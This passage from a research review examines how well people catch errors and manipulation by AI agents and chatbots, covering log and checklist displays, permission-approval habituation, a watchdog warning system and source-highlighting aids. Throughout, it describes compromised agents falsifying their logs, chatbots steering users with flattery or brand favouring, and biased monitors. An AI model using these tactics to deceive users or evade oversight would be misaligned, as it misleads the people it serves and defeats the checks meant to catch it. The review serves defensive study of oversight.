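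In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it. The cart in the browser held only two. Verifying the order required checking the log against the cart, which would have exposed the error.

The aquarium task shows that noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

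### Flowchart, citations or checklist

Many participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in a second study. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct, and could still open the full log.

- **Flowchart.** Boxes and arrows showed the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation.** A short text justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
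- **Specification.** A checklist showed which requirements the answer met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification. They also accepted every right answer with it, so they weren't just rejecting more answers. But the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, and differences that small could be due to chance. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. People spent over two minutes longer per answer with the specification and went back to the full log more often, which may be part of why it worked.

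The researchers made these displays by hand and followed the agent's log even where the log was wrong, so the checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met. A program that produced such checklists from the log would have the same weakness. A compromised agent could therefore get an unmet requirement marked as met by recording it that way in the log.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

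For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to the matching places in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. A g of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

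| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who found an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new interface than with the ordinary log, a medium-sized effect. If the times follow a bell curve, a person using the new interface would be faster than a person using the log about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the interface made no difference. Across all answers, including those where people missed the error, people using the new interface were only 12 seconds faster (g = −0.29).

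Accuracy rose only slightly, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24, and that the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting right answers.

The new interface's large effect on confidence is the most worrying result for manipulation. With the ordinary log, people who wrongly accepted an answer were much less confident than people who rightly accepted one (3.64 against 5.05). With the new interface, the two groups were about equally confident (4.82 against 4.71). A user who feels unsure may look again before paying for a hotel, and the new interface seems to have removed that doubt even though users still accepted wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed.

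Samples of 12 can reveal a problem and suggest designs worth testing, but they are too small to measure an effect precisely. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't show that the interface is useless. The interval for time includes no effect. The interval for confidence barely excludes no effect, even though the calculation treats answers from the same person as independent, which tends to make the interval too narrow. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which would have made the two interfaces perform more alike. Few people would do that in everyday use, because they delegate tasks to avoid doing them.

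### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Judging an answer by the agent's steps is reasonable, and it worked for other participants. One found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, even though the task required it.

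A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. For the aquarium task, a good plan is to look up the prices of annual passes and day tickets, multiply the day ticket price by four visits, and subtract. An agent that guesses the child's price can show the same plan as one that looks it up. Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right, and its plan looks reasonable in 95% of the successful attempts and 85% of the failed ones. Seeing a reasonable plan should then raise a user's confidence in the result only from 70% to about 72%.

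People also tended to check whatever was easiest to check. In the third study, they often confirmed the arithmetic, or that a screenshot matched the text, but missed an error elsewhere. A manipulator can exploit both habits by changing one input and leaving the rest of the process alone. Li and colleagues' travel agent worked this way, reasoning correctly from an inflated fare.

A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows the plan and hides the details. But participants also felt lost when a display left out the process. Some said a list of the agent's actions couldn't show what the agent had failed to look at.

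### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in early 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% in August. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care.

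A high approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones. A careless user refuses 30 at random and will probably approve all 10 dangerous ones. Both users approve 97% of requests. That rate doesn't prove that users approved dangerous requests unless more than 3% of requests were dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic reviewer tested at OpenAI approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of artificial ones in which the agent overstepped its task.

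To judge how carefully users review requests, researchers need separate approval rates for requests that users should allow and requests they should refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports both rates for people who don't work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others.

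They approved about 73% of requests overall, because so many of the requests overstepped the task. If only 1 request in 100 had done so and they had behaved the same way, they would have approved 93.6%, close to Anthropic's earlier figure, while still blocking 60% of the oversteps. They could clearly tell requests that overstepped from those that didn't, though they let many oversteps through.

Yan measured whether people kept an agent to its task, not whether they noticed manipulation. Some participants may have allowed extra actions because they welcomed the help. For instance, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

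### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them it was measuring whether they would approve dangerous requests. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

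This is much stronger evidence of inattention than an approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic used the result to justify making automatic review the default in its product, and it didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. But even if people caught three times as many harmful commands on their own computers, they would still miss more than half.

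Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits *habituation*, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Earlier research found that people also stop reading computer security warnings once they have seen enough of them. Alternatively, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. Placing the dangerous command at random would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic didn't say whether it did so.

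Users themselves report habituation to permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, only 3 reported reading the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. As with links in AI answers, people may well overstate how much they check.

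Much of this inattention is selective. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to catch honest mistakes when attention is limited, but it works less well against a manipulator, who can make a harmful request look like a routine part of the task.

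Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests to prevent habituation may not make people stricter. In one version of the experiment, software approved eight of the necessary actions automatically, so that seven of the ten remaining requests overstepped the task. People approved 46.1% of these seven, no lower a rate than when they judged all 18 requests. In another version, people set their own rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask", then approved 66.8% of the oversteps they were asked about. Yan didn't assign everyone to this version at random. A session of about 11 minutes may also be too short for much fatigue to set in, so fewer requests could still help someone who uses an agent all day.

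### What an approval request leaves out

Reading an approval request carefully helps only if the request contains evidence of the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80 reports, the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

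Requests that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out this limit of approving one step at a time. Suppose the traveller has forbidden the agent to send their passport to anyone. The agent asks to copy the passport into a folder of travel documents, and later asks to share the folder with the hotel. Someone who judged each request separately could approve both, and the hotel would then have the passport.

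One proposal is to make people think about a request before they can approve it. *Stop Pressing 1*, which Sabri presented at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, describes a pilot study in high-school computer science classes. Some students just confirm the agent's requests, while others first type a prediction of what the agent is about to do. Sabri compares the prediction with what the agent does, not with the agent's description of it, and counts both the planted problems that students catch and their false alarms. The pilot also tests whether a compromised agent can mislead students by writing the verification questions itself. The conference abstracts give no results.

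Making a prediction should at least stop people from approving without reading. But a misleading description of an action would lead to a wrong prediction, and the student would find out only after the agent had acted. Typing a sentence for each request would also burden someone who receives hundreds a day, so it may suit payments and deletions better than routine commands.

### Looking back afterwards

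Experienced users are less likely to approve each step individually. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they switched to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. But the more frequent interruptions don't show that they caught more problems, because someone who approves everything in advance can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

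However people supervise an agent, they may want to know later what it did. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) starts with OpenClaw, an agent that can run programs, change files and use accounts on a person's computer. Peng and Li interviewed 16 people with varying technical knowledge, some of whom had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. Participants wanted to reconstruct what the agent had touched, changed, downloaded and opened, and why. One said, "I want to know afterward exactly what it did." Some also doubted that uninstalling an agent would remove everything it had left behind, such as saved passwords or background programs.

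Peng and Li had shown participants mock-ups of displays with this information, which probably encouraged them to ask for it. But their request fits how people use agents. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, and a warning can't help them while they are away.

The researchers then designed AgentTrace, a display that shows a timeline of the agent's actions, the files and other resources it touched, the permissions it used, what prompted each action, and which changes remain. Twelve new participants examined three invented cases using both AgentTrace and an ordinary summary with a simplified log.

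| Measure | Summary and simplified log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the agent did | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning how to clean up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

These gains are much larger than the change in accuracy that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, partly because the tasks differed. A display that lists changed files directly shows whether the agent changed a file, but it can't directly show whether an aquarium pass saves money. Another reason is that AgentTrace was compared with a simplified log, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants the full log in both versions.

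The results probably overstate how much the display would help ordinary users. Participants knew they were looking for risky actions, and they saw each case twice, so the first viewing could have helped them with the second. Peng and Li didn't report how often people flagged harmless actions. The researchers also supplied an accurate record of what happened, and a compromised agent might not. A working version would need to get its list of changes from the computer itself, for example by comparing files before and after the task.

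Reviewing a log afterwards also comes too late to prevent some harm. A user can reverse a changed setting, but if the agent sent a passport scan to a stranger, the traveller can only use even an accurate log to find out which document to replace.

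## Which warnings and labels help users resist manipulation

Warnings and labels can help a traveller who still has time to choose another hotel, whereas a log usually helps only after the agent has made the booking. Different warnings and labels affect different steps towards changing a decision.

| What the intervention does | Example |
|---|---|
| Makes a clue visible | A "Sponsored" label on a hotel |
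| Prompts the user to look | An alert that interrupts an agent, or an approval request |
| Makes looking cheaper | A link that opens a source at the exact sentence |
| Changes the decision directly | A spending limit that blocks the booking |

Which of these helps most depends on where users fail. In the earlier invented case of 1,000 manipulated answers, 800 left a clue, but the user usually didn't look, and the manipulation failed only 108 times. It would fail 135 times if the other 200 answers also left a clue, or 216 times if the user instead looked twice as often. A spending limit that blocks 40% of manipulated bookings would stop 400 even if the user noticed nothing, though it would also block some legitimate bookings.

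### A watchdog beside the chat

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested defences against a chatbot that steered its users. The 150 American participants used the chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. At ten points, the chatbot used one of five tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human memories or feelings, bringing up a topic the participant hadn't asked about, or encouraging something unsafe or careless. Each time, the participant then chose whether to follow its suggestion. Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

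One group of 30 people got no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups saw an animated dog beside the chat. A separate AI model checked every message, and when it detected a tactic, the dog barked and a prompt appeared with the tactic's name and a request to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

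| Group | Manipulative messages flagged (average) | Steered advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Dismissable warnings | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The median flagging rate was 0% in every group, and 120 of the 150 participants flagged no manipulative messages. The differences in flagging between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.059). But people with dismissable warnings followed less of the steered advice than people with no help, with a plausible drop of about 8 to 28 percentage points. In one decision, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than the alternative. Half of the people with no help chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings.

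The researchers counted 54 unanswered decisions at the end of the tasks as refusals to follow the advice. These could explain the whole drop only if almost all of them came from the group with dismissable warnings.

No other defence had a statistically significant effect, but others may work too. The two briefings gave almost identical results, and combining them gives a drop of 12 points that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). This comparison was chosen only after the results were in, so it needs to be repeated. It's also unclear whether requiring a reply does harm. Compared with dismissable warnings, its true effect could be anywhere from slightly better to about 20 points worse.

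### Better choices without more awareness

Flag clicks measure reporting, and people may notice manipulation without reporting it. Someone who has just seen the barking-dog warning has little reason to flag the message as well, and people who had already written a reply flagged least.

The final questionnaire is better evidence that awareness didn't rise. Participants rated how present manipulative tactics had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. People with dismissable warnings gave an average rating of 3.12, even though they had seen about 13 warnings each, and people with no help gave an average of 3.51. The difference could be due to chance.

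A warning can help people choose better without convincing them that the chatbot is manipulative. The hotels' prices and ratings were a click away on Google, so a traveller who paused to compare them could pick the better hotel and still think the chatbot was just enthusiastic. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a warning users can dismiss works through quick, intuitive judgement, while writing a reply uses up attention people need to judge the advice. They didn't measure attention or effort, so this explanation is a guess.

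Frequent interruptions may instead have made people reluctant to accept any suggestion. The conversations also included choices without manipulation, but the researchers measured only whether people followed the steered advice, so the experiment can't show whether people were resisting manipulation or were reluctant to take any advice.

People flagged only 4.0% of the flattering messages but followed 77.0% of the advice in them, the highest rate for any tactic. They flagged claims of human experience most often (14.0%) and still followed 73.3% of that advice. They followed only 29.3% of the advice that favoured particular brands.

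The low flagging rate suggests that people seldom think of a compliment as manipulation, which fits the results of *The Siren Song of LLMs*. These figures don't establish that flattery is the most persuasive tactic, though. The chatbot complimented people and then made a suggestion, which may have been good, and nobody got the same suggestion without the compliment. When the chatbot favoured a brand, by contrast, people had a named alternative, which in the case of the hotels was clearly better.

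### Colours under quotations

Coloured marks can make a clue visible, and precise links can make it easier to check. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the two together in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*. In the study, 26 creative professionals spent 20 minutes developing climate stories with each of two versions of an AI assistant. Both versions quoted from a library of 162 documents and gave numbered citations. One version also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source. Clicking an underline opened the source at that passage.

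| Average per person | Citations only | With coloured underlines | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations or underlines | 3.46 | 21.35 | < 0.001 |
| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.26 |
| Source views under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.04 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | 0.04 |
| Perceived ease of verification (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.38 | 0.67 |
| Information overload (1 to 7) | 2.15 | 2.88 | 0.07 |

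The sixfold rise in hovers exaggerates the increase in checking. In the coloured version, 525 of the 555 hovers were over underlined text, which the other version didn't have. Hovers over the numbered citations fell from about 90 to 30. Some hovers over underlined text may also have been accidental.

There is better evidence that the colours directed attention to doubtful quotations. People who hovered over both kinds of underline did so about 3.2 times for each doubtful quotation and 0.9 times for each green one. Of the 1,340 quotations the assistant produced, 84 had yellow or red underlines, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of these were wrong. The assistant had invented or misattributed most of them. The researchers didn't check the green quotations, so the number of errors the colours missed is unknown. They also didn't measure whether participants kept wrong quotations out of their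 stories.

These errors were unintentional, and the colours would reveal manipulation only if it altered a quotation. An accurate quotation from a planted page would still get a green underline.

### Notes that were wrong on purpose

Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, had earlier tested what happens when such aids are wrong. Each of 160 crowd workers rated ten short answers, some of which contained errors or left out a point of view. For 128 of the workers, the answers came with notes on the source, the system's confidence and, where relevant, the answer's limitations. Half of these workers got deliberately wrong notes, which cited a source that didn't support the answer, showed low confidence for good answers and high confidence for flawed ones, and gave an irrelevant limitation.

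Workers rated answers with wrong notes as slightly less useful, but this doesn't mean they caught the mistakes, since someone who believes a low confidence score will find a good answer less useful. No worker commented that a source didn't match its answer, and some praised the wrong notes. The irrelevant limitations didn't significantly lower ratings of how well the assistant explained its limits, even though the researchers had made them easy to spot.

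People rated answers without notes as the most useful, whether or not the answers were flawed. The researchers suggest this is because reading notes takes effort, or because notes make people more critical. A company that chose its safeguards by user ratings might therefore remove one that was working.

### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose an explanation for why people use some aids and ignore others. A person can rely on the AI, check its answer or do the task alone. Checking is attractive when it takes much less effort than doing the task and a mistake would have significant consequences.

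The researchers tested this account in five studies with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted its route, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Highlighting made people accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, where finding the way alone was hard, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because following them took too much work. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong answers.

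The maze answers were easy to check because anyone who looked closely could see when a route crossed a wall, whereas a manipulator would try to hide the problem. Practice rounds had also shown participants that the AI made mistakes, but a user who believes that manipulation almost never happens has little reason to make even an easy check.

Checking also takes attention. In Skitka's flight experiment, people busy with other tasks followed most of the wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen.

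### Predictions for text, speech and agents

Applied to the three answer forms, the account makes different predictions, which Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test.

| Answer form | Effort of doing the task alone | Effort of checking | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with citations | Moderate | Low if the link opens the right passage, otherwise close to a new search | People check precise links and ignore vague ones |
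| Speech | Moderate | About the same as a new search | People rely on the answer or start again on a screen |
| Agent's action | High | Low for price and dates, high for the choice itself | People check the booking's details but not whether it was a good choice |

The prediction for text fits what Yazan and colleagues observed. Their participants often searched the web themselves but hardly ever opened the chatbot's links. Those links may have saved them little effort.

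To check a spoken claim, a listener has to remember it, pick up another device and find the source. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) notes that companion apps and screens help only if users use them after asking aloud.

Agents offer the most room for improvement because booking a trip yourself takes far more work than reading a good summary of the booking. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that alerts seemed to help most on tasks where participants could check the agent's output quickly.

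Warnings and labels don't help much against omission, because checking for it means doing the task the user wanted to avoid. On this account, most people won't check, whatever the form of the answer. More would if they had an independent shortlist, because comparing two lists is quicker than making one.

### Warnings that people hear

A spoken warning reaches listeners without a second device. Gover and Sharevski (2021), in *Two Truths and a Lie*, tested such warnings on 304 people, who heard recordings of Alexa reading either a misleading or an accurate tweet about COVID-19 vaccines. Some people heard beforehand that the tweet had broken Twitter's rules on misleading information. Others heard a suggestion afterwards to get the facts about COVID-19, and the rest heard no warning.

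Neither warning significantly changed how accurate people thought the misleading tweet was. But people rated the accurate tweet about 0.6 standard deviations less accurate when it came after the spoken warning about Twitter's rules, which was false for that tweet. The experiment used one tweet of each kind, so the difference in the warning's effect may be due to those particular tweets. It also measured belief in misinformation, not whether people detected steering by an assistant.

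*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024) tested a subtler signal, a computer voice that slowed down when reading back uncertain transcriptions. The 48 participants dictated sentences, listened to the software's transcriptions and judged whether they contained errors. They were right 85% of the time when the voice slowed only for uncertain transcriptions, 80% when it always read at normal speed and 76% when it was always slow. Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant. This signal wouldn't expose manipulation, because an assistant may not be uncertain about a recommendation that someone has instructed it to make.

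*Everything We Hear* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Gadiraju and Spina, 2024) proposed sound effects to alert podcast listeners to misinformation but reported no experiment. *Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, 2026) found that nudges from a wearable fact-checker helped people tell true information from false. Neither paper tested a warning about a voice assistant that was secretly steering its listener.

### Whether warnings make people too trusting

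One objection to warnings is that they make a system look well guarded, so people trust it more. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, some participants reported feeling safer after an alert even though they had missed the attack. Trust also rose with the coloured underlines that Xu and colleagues tested, but this may have been reasonable, since the colours exposed many wrong quotations. In *AI Watchdog*, trust in AI after the tasks did not differ significantly between the groups, though with 30 people per group, only a large difference would have been detectable.

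*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some of 52 respondents took a disclaimer on AI information as a sign of honesty. This is weak evidence that disclaimers raise trust. Respondents rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 to 3.40 out of 5 when an advice text had one and at 3.12 when it had none, so these ratings evidently didn't measure the disclaimer's effect.

Even if warnings make unmarked answers look safer, they can still reduce how much manipulated advice people follow. Suppose people follow 72% of manipulated advice without a warning system, but with one they follow 50% of the manipulated advice it marks and 80% of what it misses. The system then reduces the total if it marks more than about 27% of manipulated advice, and increases it if it marks less.

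### Faulty and captured warnings

The model behind the watchdog made many mistakes. In the group with dismissable warnings, it detected about 87% of the planned manipulation but also gave a warning on about 23% of the other messages. Roughly a third of its warnings were false alarms, even though the researchers had planned manipulation in 10 of every 28 messages. If only 1 message in 100 were manipulative, the same error rates would make only about 1 warning in 27 correct, and users would soon have good reason to ignore the warnings.

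False alarms can also do direct harm, as the false warning about the accurate tweet did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say the research on the wearable fact-checker also showed that a mistaken monitor can turn people away from accurate information.

Someone who controlled the warnings could exploit this. A hotel chain that owned the watchdog could have it warn users about recommendations for competitors and stay silent about its own hotels. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and note that their warnings changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation. The hotel chain's watchdog could therefore steer people without their noticing. It would also read every conversation and could learn which users are easiest to influence.

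The researchers recommend independent audits and running the monitor on the user's own device. Running it locally keeps conversations private but does not make a biased monitor less biased. Users can notice a false alarm, but they can't tell when the monitor has failed to warn them, so an audit would have to include manipulated messages that favour the monitor's owner.
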